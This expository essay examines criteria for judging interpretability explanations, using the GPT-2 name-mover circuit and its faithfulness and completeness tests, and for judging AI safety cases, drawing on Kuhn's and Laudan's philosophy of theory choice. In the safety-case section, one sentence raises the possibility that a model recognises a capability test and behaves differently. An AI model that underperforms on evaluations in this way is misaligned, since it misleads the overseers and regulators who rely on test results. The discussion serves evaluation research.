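# Criteria for judging whether an interpretability explanation or a safety case is adequate

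## Explanations, safety cases and what it means for one to be adequate

An interpretability explanation is an account of how a neural network produces some behaviour. Researchers write explanations to understand, predict or change a network. A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. Developers write safety cases to support decisions such as whether to release a model. Anyone judging an explanation or a safety case needs a standard for telling whether it is sound. Philosophers of science face a similar problem with scientific theories. Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, for example, disagreed over how far the rules of scientific method can settle a choice between rival theories.

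### Interpretability explanations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very large number of arithmetic steps. Its developers choose the design and the training procedure, and training sets the parameters, the numbers that determine what each step does. Anyone with access to the network can read every parameter and still not know how it performs a particular task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can measure and manipulate every atom but still has to explain how the whole system behaves.

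Mechanistic interpretability research looks for such explanations inside the network. Its basic terms are activation, feature and circuit. Activations are the values a network computes between receiving an input and producing an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as the colour blue. The structure has to predict when the concept is present, and changing it has to change the network's behaviour accordingly. Features often do not correspond to single artificial neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

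Researchers test a proposed circuit with interventions, in which they change an internal value and see how the output changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution.

A well-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another. According to their explanation, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

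Three "name mover" heads do the last step, and Wang and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence that these heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence. The heads direct most of their attention to the correct name (0.59 on average, out of 1). When the researchers simulated a head that attended perfectly to a single name, that name was among the five most likely next words in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also replaced individual heads' activations with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names. For a few heads near the end of the network, this sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

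*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of work as decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and then validating the description. If validation fails, either the decomposition or the description has to change.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including car making and healthcare, have since adopted them. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI*, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

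*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives are the top-level claim and state what has to be true for the system to be safe enough. The arguments explain why the objectives hold, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case is valid. A safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. It has to show that the risk is acceptable, so a list of good practices that the developer followed is not enough.

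A very short safety case for a language model might run as follows:

- Claim: the model, offered through an online service with its current safeguards, cannot give a beginner serious help in producing a dangerous pathogen.
- Argument: producing one takes several difficult steps, and a model that performs poorly on all of them adds little to what the beginner could do alone.
- Evidence: the model scored below a limit set by specialists on tests of each step, and outside testers failed to get better results from it.

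Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument and sketch a fuller one. In their sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They also allow for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and they require a new case once the model has passed that margin. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sufficient. For systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities, the developer would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm.

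The developer normally writes the safety case. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, makes the decision. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

For AI, these arrangements are still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. Outside scrutiny is also limited. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide, October 2026) reports that both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, but the scheme is voluntary and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen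 internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) reports that much of the testing still takes place within the companies that develop the models.

### Why both are hard to judge

An explanation can be used as evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour, as one type of evidence that a safety case may contain. Either an explanation or a safety case can look convincing and be wrong.

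An explanation can fit everything a researcher has checked and still misdescribe the network. Two networks may give identical outputs while computing them in very different ways, as Barez and colleagues point out, so agreement with the outputs does not establish the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that matches its internal steps, and they contrast the second with "just-so stories" that give only an illusion of understanding. Numerical scores do not remove this risk. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that automatic scores for verbal descriptions of features can be high even when the structure being described is random.

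In the name-copying example, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that do not normally copy the name but start to do so when the name movers are knocked out. Ablating the name movers therefore understates their contribution in the intact network, because other heads compensate for part of the loss. The explanation also covers only attention heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all but the first of the model's other large processing blocks, the model could no longer do the task, and they left the role of those blocks to later work.

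A safety case can fail in a similar way. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and review. They add that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that only justifies a conclusion already reached. Feakins and colleagues see this risk in AI, where the argument in many cases is that a finished model is safe because testing found no problems. They note that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many.

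In the pathogen example, the model might have scored poorly because it lacks the ability, because the testers were unskilled, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently. Barez and colleagues list this last possibility among the known limits of behavioural testing. AISI makes a related point about red teams, groups whose job is to try to break a system's safety measures. A red team's failure to find a problem counts as evidence only if there are positive reasons to think the search was reliable, for example that the team was capable and had good incentives to succeed.

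In both cases the person judging usually cannot compare the document with the truth. A researcher can read all the activations in a language model but has no known correct account of the mechanism they implement. A reviewer cannot confirm a yearly risk of one in ten million by watching the system for a few months. Both have to rely on indirect tests, so the quality of their judgement depends on what those tests can show.

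### Adequate for what purpose

An explanation or a safety case is adequate when it is good enough for a stated purpose. Without a purpose, "adequate" has no clear meaning here, because what is enough for one use may be far too little for another.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that what makes a system opaque to someone depends on that person's interests and prior knowledge. They discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers found that sticking a label with the word "phone" on an apple made the model classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential parts of an image would pick out the label, which may be all that a developer needs to debug that one error, but it would not explain why the model relied on the label. By studying the model's internals, researchers found neurons that respond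 both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made similar errors easy to predict. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a system with the same weakness scanning for weapons at an airport. Whoever approves that system would have to know how it will behave on untested inputs.

Scientific understanding requires something different again. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations reliably predict a refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be read from that part of the network. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may also say that intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that this is the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model. The first result might be enough for a simple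 monitor on familiar kinds of input, but a scientist who wants to know how refusal works would find both incomplete.

Safety cases vary with purpose in the same way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It sets out claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. The decision is whether to fund further work, so the claim is only that a deployment case could be made once certain controls are in place and the evidence meets its objectives. A reviewer could reasonably find the case adequate for the funding decision but not for releasing the agent.

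### Excluding, ranking and certifying

We can use a standard to exclude an explanation or safety case, to rank several from better to worse, or to certify one as good enough for its purpose. A standard that works for one of these uses will not necessarily work for the others.

In the pathogen example, if a tester gets the model to guide a beginner through the difficult steps, the claim of inability is false and the safety case fails. If a hundred testers try and fail, the claim may still be false. Barez and colleagues state the general rule that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Behavioural testing is therefore a good standard for excluding false inability claims, but it cannot certify true ones on its own.

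An explanation can also rank above a rival without being certified as adequate. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one, using criteria they had developed. Their circuit did significantly better but still failed the most demanding tests. The comparison gave a reason to prefer their circuit, but it did not establish whether the circuit was good enough for any particular use.

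Some standards do not give a clear result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of interpretability methods on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. No family meets all three criteria, and five of the twelve ratings are "maybe", so readers who want to accept or reject a method on those points must decide for themselves.

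### Three questions to ask of any standard

Three questions help to show what a given standard can do:

1. Does applying it need an analyst's choice?
2. What does it exclude?
3. How many candidates does it leave?

An analyst's choice is a setting that a test needs but does not specify, such as the metric, the comparison data or the pass mark. Ablation involves such a choice because the researcher has to replace a head's activation with some other value to remove its contribution. Wang and colleagues used the head's average activation because they considered zero arbitrary and found that it gave noisy results. They then had to decide which sentences to average over. They chose sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept some of the information that helps with the task. The choice of metric can also affect the verdict on a circuit. GPT-2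 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability it gives to the right name is only 49%. Two researchers who set pass marks on different figures could therefore reach different verdicts on the same circuit.

The second question is what a candidate would have to get wrong to fail. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that checks circuit explanations against a list of guidelines, including whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the task and whether the result holds on new data. An explanation with no evidence on one of these points fails that check. But the tool evaluates the reported evidence, so a well-documented explanation could pass and still be wrong.

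The same audit shows why it matters how many explanations survive. Its example, a toy circuit for the name-prediction task, passed most of the checks. It failed two because nobody had repeated the search from different starting points or examined what happened when two components were equally good candidates for removal. Either step might have produced a different circuit, so the one presented could be one of several equally plausible solutions.

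In the pathogen case, the analyst's choices include the limit on the test scores and how much effort testers put in. The tests exclude any model that shows the ability under those conditions. A model that passes may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the scores alone.

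## Determinate and ambiguous rules in the philosophy of science

A scientist whose experiment goes wrong may not know whether the fault lies in the theory or in something else they relied on, just as a reviewer may not know what poor test scores mean. Philosophers of science have long argued about how far rules can help. Thomas Kuhn held that the shared standards of science guide a choice between rival theories without dictating it. Larry Laudan replied that some standards are precise enough to settle the choice in particular cases.

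### When a prediction fails

Philosophers associate Karl Popper with a simple rule, which Laudan states in *Demystifying Underdetermination* as an instruction to reject theories that have known falsifying instances. The logic is sound, because a theory that implies a false prediction must itself be false.

A theory rarely implies a prediction on its own. Scientists have to add assumptions about the starting conditions, the instruments and other parts of nature. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false. This is the Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

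Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, describes an example from astronomy. If the earth travels round the sun, as Copernicus held, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. The best observers of the time, including Tycho Brahe, saw no shift. An astronomer could conclude that the earth stands still, or that the stars are too far away for anyone to see the shift. The second explanation required distances that seemed incredible, and it looked like an excuse to save the theory, but it was correct, and astronomers have since measured the shift for the nearer stars. Anyone who had applied Popper's rule to Copernicus's theory alone would have rejected it, when the error was in the assumed distance to the stars.

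Quine went much further, writing that we can hold on to any statement "come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. Laudan replies that what is logically possible may still be unreasonable. We can always make a theory compatible with awkward evidence by dropping one of the assumptions that led to the failed prediction, but then we lose everything else that the assumption helped to explain, and the evidence that came with it. Nobody has shown that a suitable replacement assumption always exists, or that it would be reasonable to prefer the revised theory to a rival that needs no revision. Quine conceded in a letter that his thesis is untenable on any non-trivial reading.

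Duhem's own position was milder. Hempel recalls in *Scientific Rationality* that Duhem thought scientists have to use "good sense" to decide which assumption to give up. Duhem accepted that good sense is vague, and that supporters of an old theory and a new one may quarrel for a long time while both claim to have it on their side.

### Kuhn's five criteria

Kuhn's book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described how scientists abandon one broad framework, or paradigm, for another. He wrote that proof cannot settle such a change, and that a scientist who resists the new theory for life does not thereby violate any scientific standard. Some critics took this to mean that theory choice is a matter of mob psychology. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, called this a total misunderstanding and listed five characteristics of a good theory:

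- Accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- Scope: its consequences extend well beyond the facts that it was first meant to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to new relationships among known ones.

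Kuhn regarded these criteria as standard and agreed that they play a vital role, but he saw two difficulties in using them. Each criterion is imprecise, so scientists may legitimately disagree about how it applies to a particular case. The criteria also conflict, so a scientist who goes by accuracy may prefer one theory while one who goes by scope prefers its rival.

Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put a motionless earth at the centre, and Copernicus's. Astronomers could compare the simplicity of the two systems in different ways. Calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about the same work in both. But to explain the general pattern of a planet's motion, Copernicus needed one circle per planet, while Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared about the number of circles, but Kuhn points out that most astronomers worked on calculating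 positions.

Other criteria did not settle the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus. Consistency with other theories favoured Ptolemy, because a motionless earth was part of the accepted physics that also explained how stones fall and how water pumps work. Accuracy gave no reason to switch, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kepler would not have made those improvements unless he already had other reasons to prefer a sun-centred system.

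A single criterion, such as accuracy, can also favor different theories in different areas. Eighteenth-century chemists had two theories of burning. In the older theory, a burning substance gives off phlogiston; in the newer one, it combines with oxygen. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights that chemists measured before and after a reaction, which supporters of phlogiston had hardly tried to explain. The phlogiston theory explained why metals are much more alike than the ores they come from. Each theory was more accurate in one area, so chemists had to decide which area mattered more. Kuhn thought they could differ on this without breaking any of the criteria.

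Kuhn concluded that the criteria function "not as rules, which determine choice, but values, which influence it", a passage that Norton (2021) quotes and criticises in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*. The criteria are ambiguous rules because two scientists equally committed to accuracy and simplicity may still choose different theories, just as two citizens who both value free speech and public safety may disagree about a particular law. Kuhn saw an advantage in this. According to Hempel's summary, Kuhn thought that a new theory needs a few early supporters to explore it, but that science would become unstable if everyone rushed to each new idea.

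### Laudan's reply

Laudan agrees that "simplicity" and "fruitfulness" are vague. He says that most people who study scientific method avoid such terms for exactly that reason, and that Kuhn was wrong to treat them as typical. Laudan offers three other standards:

- Internal consistency: a theory that does not contradict itself is better than one that does.
- Surprising predictions: a theory is better if it has correctly predicted things that scientists would not have expected from their background assumptions.
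- Varied tests: a theory is better if scientists have tested it on many different kinds of phenomena, and not just on similar ones.

Laudan thinks some rules are precise enough to settle some cases. Descartes held that light travels instantaneously and also that it travels faster in dense materials than in thin ones. Since nothing can be faster than instantaneous, his optics was inconsistent. Laudan also thinks it obvious that Newton's physics made successful, surprising predictions of a kind that Aristotle's did not.

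The rest of the reply depends on a distinction between two claims. The non-uniqueness thesis is that any theory with evidence in its favour has at least one equally well-supported rival. The egalitarian thesis is that every theory is as well supported as any of its rivals, so the evidence for a flat earth is as good as the evidence for a round one.

Laudan accepts that non-uniqueness may be true in general and is certainly true in some cases. Suppose that astronomers' only evidence is the directions in which they see the planets, and their only rule is that a theory should fit the observations. Every observation that supports Copernicus's theory will then support Ptolemy's equally well. The rule still excludes any theory that puts Mars in the wrong part of the sky.

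Only the egalitarian thesis would make rules of method pointless, since no rule could then give grounds for choosing one theory over another. Laudan finds no good argument for it. He attributes it to Kuhn and to Quine's early work, and accuses both of assuming what they needed to prove.

### The shape of the earth

To show that the egalitarian thesis is false, Laudan needs only one case in which a rule and some evidence settle a choice between two theories. He takes one from the early eighteenth century. Newton's mechanics implied that the earth's rotation would make it bulge at the equator and flatten it at the poles. Followers of Descartes expected the earth to be either a perfect sphere or stretched from pole to pole.

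Both sides accepted the surveying methods of the day. If the earth is flatter at the poles, one degree of latitude covers a longer distance there than near the equator, so surveyors could find the earth's shape by comparing measurements from the two regions. The Academy of Sciences in Paris sent expensive expeditions to Lapland and Peru to take these measurements. On Laudan's account, the scientists who assembled the evidence generally sympathised with the Cartesian side, but they agreed with everyone else that the earth is wider at the equator. People took the result as decisive evidence for Newton's system over Descartes's.

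Laudan thinks the scientists were following roughly this rule: when two theories make conflicting predictions, and a test presupposes neither, accept the theory whose prediction is correct and reject the other. He claims that anyone who accepted both this rule and the measurements had to reject Descartes's system. He does not ask whether the rule is a good one.

This rule is determinate, at least in this case. Everyone agreed on what each theory predicted and how to measure the earth, so nobody had a further choice to make. The rule excluded Descartes's system as it then stood, but left Newton's in place along with any other theory that implied the same bulge, including theories nobody had thought of yet. Laudan does not claim that the expeditions proved Newton right or that the rule excluded every possible rival.

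### How well Laudan's standards work

Internal consistency is the clearest of Laudan's three standards. If a theory implies both a statement and its opposite, part of the theory is false, and we can see that without choosing a measure or a threshold. But consistency was also on Kuhn's list, so the two men differ less here than the reply suggests. It also excludes few serious candidates, since Kuhn notes that Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems were both internally consistent. Norton, in a course note at the University of Pittsburgh (2011), says that scientists who find a contradiction may discard the theory or instead look for a consistent one close to it.

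The other half of Kuhn's criterion, consistency with accepted theories, shows that an unambiguous criterion can still mislead. Kuhn says it "spoke unequivocally" for the earth-centred tradition. Astronomers who relied on it alone would have agreed with one another and chosen the wrong system, because the accepted physics was mistaken.

Surprise is harder to judge. Salmon discusses the wave theory of light, which implies that a bright spot will appear in the middle of a small round object's shadow. Anyone who knows only ordinary shadows would find this very unlikely. But a scientist weighing the wave theory already knows what it implies, so the spot cannot be completely unexpected.

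In an invented example, two scientists agree that the spot is certain to appear if the wave theory is true and has a 1% chance of appearing if it is false. The first gives the theory a 10% chance of being true, and so expects the spot with a probability of about 11%. The second gives the theory a 50% chance, and so expects the spot with a probability of just over 50%. The same prediction is therefore surprising to the first scientist but not to the second. Salmon argues that using the objective probability does not solve this problem. If the wave theory is true, the spot appears every time, so its objective probability is 1 and its appearance is not surprising. He concludes that surprise has to be a matter of personal expectation.

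Someone who applies Laudan's standard therefore has to decide whose expectations count. The choice may not matter in his own comparison of Newton with Aristotle, because the gap between the theories is so wide, but it will matter when the theories are closer. Similarly, someone who applies the standard about different kinds of phenomena has to decide which phenomena are different in kind.

Laudan admits that his standards have "some fuzziness around the edges". He thinks this does not matter, because he only has to show that the standards rule out some choices between theories. This is a good answer to the egalitarian thesis, but a much weaker one to Kuhn's point that criteria can conflict. One theory may make more surprising predictions while its rival has passed a wider range of tests, and Laudan does not say which should count for more. A mathematical impossibility result limits how far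 any method of combining rankings can resolve such conflicts.

The rule in the earth case has a different weakness. It works only when the two sides can find a neutral test. McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, distinguishes shallow revolutions from deep ones. The discovery of X-rays was a shallow revolution. It upset some laboratory procedures, but scientists agreed on how to test whether the rays were real. In a deep revolution, the two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence or as a proper explanation. One of McMullin's examples is the dispute between Descartes's followers and Newton's, which Laudan uses to show a rule at work.

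The two accounts are compatible. People can agree on how to measure the earth and still disagree about what a good theory should do. The Cartesians thought the Newtonians relied on an improper form of explanation, so a Cartesian could have accepted that the earth bulges while denying that Newton had properly explained why. Laudan's rule settles the choice for people who agree to judge theories by their predictions, and he does not try to show that everyone must judge them that way.

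### Whether Kuhn thought all theories equal

Laudan's criticism also depends on his reading of Kuhn. He quotes Kuhn's statement that every choice between theories depends on a mixture of objective and subjective factors, and that the shared criteria are not enough to determine what individual scientists decide. Laudan takes this to mean that the shared criteria can never justify choosing one theory over another. He argues that this could be true only if every theory had as much support as its rivals.

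This last step is open to question, because the shared criteria might rule out many theories and still leave room for disagreement about the rest. Suppose a third theory of burning had explained neither the weights that chemists measured nor the similarity of metals. Chemists who disagreed about oxygen and phlogiston could all have rejected it, whichever kind of accuracy they thought more important. Kuhn's argument also requires only that the criteria allow chemists to rank the oxygen and phlogiston theories differently, not that the two have equal support.

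Several of Kuhn's statements fit this weaker view. Hempel quotes him as saying that one scientific theory "is not as good as another" for doing what scientists normally do. McMullin quotes his remark that good reasons can be "ultimately decisive for the group", even though they do not compel each member. Kuhn also described measurement as a powerful weapon in a battle between two theories. In the 1977 essay he says accuracy usually lets scientists tell theories apart, but not in a way that regularly leads to a clear choice.

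Laudan has more support in the 1962 book. There Kuhn wrote that each group uses its own paradigm to defend that paradigm, and that the two sides share too few premises and values for either to have a compelling argument. McMullin thinks Kuhn later softened this position. By 1977 Kuhn was describing accuracy, scope and fruitfulness as permanent attributes of science, at least roughly speaking. McMullin finds it ironic that this is a stronger claim than Laudan was willing to make. On McMullin's account, Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that the values scientists use to judge theories change gradually and for reasons.

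Laudan's argument therefore works well against the egalitarian thesis and some passages in the earlier book. But it does not show that the criteria in the later essay are determinate, and Kuhn's examples give good reason to think they often are not.

### One formula with different inputs

Salmon tries to reconcile a precise rule with the disagreements Kuhn describes. He uses Bayes's theorem, a formula for calculating the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence.

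He introduces it with a factory that makes can openers. A new machine makes 5,000 a day, of which 1% are defective. An old machine makes 1,000 a day, of which 3% are defective. The new machine produces 50 defective can openers a day and the old one produces 30. If a can opener picked at random is defective, the probability that it came from the new machine is 50/80, or 5/8. The old machine has the higher fault rate, but the new machine makes so many more can openers that it is still the more likely source.

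For two theories T1 and T2 and a piece of evidence E, the same reasoning gives this formula:

P(T1 | E) / P(T2 | E) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(E | T1) / P(E | T2)]

The left-hand side compares the theories' probabilities given the evidence. The first ratio on the right compares their prior probabilities, or how plausible each theory was before the evidence. The second compares their likelihoods, or how probable the evidence would be if each theory were true. All of these probabilities are conditional on background knowledge.

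Kuhn asked whether all rational scientists use one formula that gives them the same answer, or use different formulas. Salmon suggests that they may use the same formula and put different numbers into it. Scientists judge the prior probabilities from their training and experience, and they can reasonably disagree about them.

With enough evidence, such differences may stop mattering. Salmon uses a coin that lands heads 63 times in 100 tosses, and compares the hypothesis that it is fair with the hypothesis that it lands heads 60% of the time. The result is about 25 times more probable if the coin is biased. Someone who initially thought a fair coin 10 times more likely should now favour the biased coin by about 2.5 to 1, while someone who thought it 100 times more likely should still favour the fair coin by about 4 to 1. If the same proportion of heads continues for 500 tosses, the result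 is about 10 million times more probable if the coin is biased, and both people should favour that hypothesis.

This works because everyone can calculate how probable the tosses are under each hypothesis. Scientists cannot always do so. Salmon gives the phases of Venus as a clear case where they can. Copernicus's system implies that Venus will show a wide range of phases, from a thin crescent to an almost full disc, while Ptolemy's implies that it will always look like a crescent. When Galileo saw the full range through his telescope, the likelihood of that observation was 1 under Copernicus's system and 0 under Ptolemy's, and a theory with a likelihood of 0 ends up with a probability of 0 whatever its prior. Astronomers had also failed to see the stars shift as the Earth moved, but the likelihood of that under Copernicus's system depended on how far away the stars were, which nobody knew.

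The formula also has limits as a standard. It compares only the theories that scientists have thought of, so a theory may rank first and still be false. It also leaves out some of the reasons scientists prefer one theory to another. Salmon notes that one such reason, scope, concerns how much a theory tells us, which is separate from how probable it is. Scientists also still use Newton's theory to calculate the earth's orbit, although they know it is strictly false, because the error is tiny and the more accurate theory takes far more work.

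### Why the word "values" matters

Norton accepts that Kuhn's criteria influence a choice without determining it, but he objects to calling them values. People usually value things for their own sake, and they have some freedom to choose what they value. Norton thinks scientists look for simplicity because they hope it will lead them towards the truth. Whether it does depends on the world, and scientists cannot make it a good guide by deciding to value it.

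Norton presses the objection further in the University of Pittsburgh note. A cult might also have a stable set of vague, conflicting values that its members argue about. Those values would probably not include accuracy, but Norton says that Kuhn's account does not depend on which values are on the list. Kuhn replied that he did not claim to have solved the problem of induction, the question of why past experience is a guide to the future. Norton calls this a false dilemma, because a philosopher can show that a criterion tends to lead towards the truth in some cases without solving that problem or producing a formula for theory choice.

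McMullin makes this kind of argument but keeps the word "values". He treats accurate prediction and explanation as the goals of science, and most other criteria as means to them. Scientists can then justify a criterion by looking at how well it has worked in the past, or by showing why a theory that meets it should be more likely to predict and explain well. One such criterion is coherence, which for McMullin means the absence of features added only to fit the facts.

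Norton thinks that simplicity works, where it does, because it stands in for background facts about a particular subject. On this view, disagreement about a vague criterion is partly about facts. Salmon also thinks that the right degree of simplicity varies between fields. He cites a critic who thought it too simple to say, as Freud did, that every slip of the tongue has a hidden meaning. When the critic's six-year-old daughter asked for help cutting her "meef", the critic thought it more likely that she had merged "meat" and "beef" than that she was repressing something.

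A better understanding of why a criterion works does not necessarily make it determinate. Kuhn wrote elsewhere that the appeal of Copernicus's system was a matter of taste. McMullin disagreed because he thought the system explained things Ptolemy could only assume. For instance, Mercury and Venus always appear close to the sun. This follows from their orbits in Copernicus's system, but Ptolemy had to add a special condition to get the same result. Kuhn knew about this condition and called Copernicus's account more natural, but he thought Ptolemy's system explained the facts just as completely. He and McMullin agreed about how the two systems worked but disagreed about which of them counted as an explanation.

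Hempel instead calls a procedure rational if, given what people know, it offers the best chance of reaching a particular goal. He accepts both of Kuhn's difficulties but rejects the charge that Kuhn made science irrational. If scientists choose a theory partly because of attitudes they absorbed in training, without reasoning about goals and means, he would call that part of the choice neither rational nor irrational. He also points out that Kuhn's difficulties do not prove precise rules impossible, and he expects progress on rules for more limited purposes. For example, an engineer deciding whether to release a batch of ball bearings can test a random sample and apply explicit criteria to the result.

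### What a rule can settle

A rule may exclude some candidates without selecting one from the rest. Laudan takes an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. A simple rule of induction is to assume that a pattern that has held in many cases will continue. This rule excludes the hypothesis that all emeralds are red, but not the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", an invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", so the rule as it stands gives no reason to prefer either.

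Hempel's minimum conditions for accepting a set of scientific statements also work by exclusion. The statements must be testable and have been tested successfully, they must not be known to contradict one another, and anyone who accepts them must also accept whatever follows from them. Hempel says these conditions concern what could count as scientific knowledge at all, not the choice between competing theories.

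Whether a rule is determinate depends on the case and on what people agree about the evidence. Laudan's rule gave one answer about the shape of the earth, but it may not give one for Salmon's two pieces of evidence about Copernicus and Ptolemy. Copernicus was right about the phases of Venus and Ptolemy was wrong, so the rule requires us to accept Copernicus. The second piece of evidence is that astronomers saw no shift in the stars. If Copernicus's system implies a visible shift, the same rule requires us to accept Ptolemy, which contradicts the result from Venus. If the stars may be too far away for us to see a shift, the theories make no conflicting predictions and the rule does not apply. Astronomers who accepted the rule could therefore disagree about the result.

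A determinate rule can also give a bad answer. Laudan mentions the rule "always prefer the later theory", whose only merit is that it is clear. Even a sensible rule may select a false theory if the best available theory is false. Tycho Brahe proposed a third system, in which the sun goes round the earth and the other planets go round the sun. It gave the right phases for Venus and implied no shift in the stars. If astronomers assumed that the stars were fairly close, Laudan's own rule would have favoured Tycho over Ptolemy because of Venus, and over Copernicus because of the stars. Salmon considers Tycho's system the best available until Newton's mechanics, even though it wrongly held that the earth stands still.

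## Intervention tests: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

If a proposed circuit is the mechanism of a behaviour, the network should still show that behaviour when researchers switch off everything outside it. They can test this prediction by experiment and report the result as a number, so this kind of intervention test seems closer to measuring the shape of the earth than to judging which theory is simpler. But such tests give a definite answer only if researchers who run the same test on the same circuit reach the same verdict.

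### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the 26-head circuit for name prediction in GPT-2 small, also proposed three criteria for judging it. All three use the same measure of performance, the logit difference. Before a language model picks the next word, it gives every possible word a score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name, so it is positive when the model gives the right name a higher probability.

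In the formulas below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, K is a set of the circuit's components, and F is the average logit difference over many sentences. The researchers compute F(C) by ablating every attention head outside the circuit. C \ K is the circuit with K ablated as well, and M \ K is the full model with only K ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit should perform about as well as the model.
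- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of components in C. The circuit and the model should respond to damage in the same way.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for at least one set K of the circuit's other components. Each component should make a difference in some circumstances.

The full model's average logit difference was 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, at about 3.10, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. The formula doesn't set a passing threshold, so readers still have to decide whether 87% is enough.

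The percentage also depends on the scale. The model's logit difference of 3.56 means it gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one, while the circuit's difference of 3.10 means about 22 times. Measured by this probability ratio, the circuit keeps only about 63% of the model's performance.

### A faithful circuit can be incomplete

Wang and colleagues explain the need for completeness with a toy example. A network contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, and either can do the task alone. F is 4 when at least one circuit works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who finds only C1 gets a perfect faithfulness score, because |4 − 4| = 0, but misses half of the mechanism.

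C1 fails the completeness test. Let K be the whole of C1. Ablating K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, so its score is 0, while the full model still has C2 and scores 4, which is the largest possible difference.

The same example shows why the minimality formula includes a set K. If the researcher proposes both circuits together and ablates one component of C1, performance doesn't change, because C2 still performs the task. Every component would therefore look unnecessary. If the researcher ablates C2 first, taking C2 as K, then removing a component of C1 destroys the performance, which shows that the component has a role.

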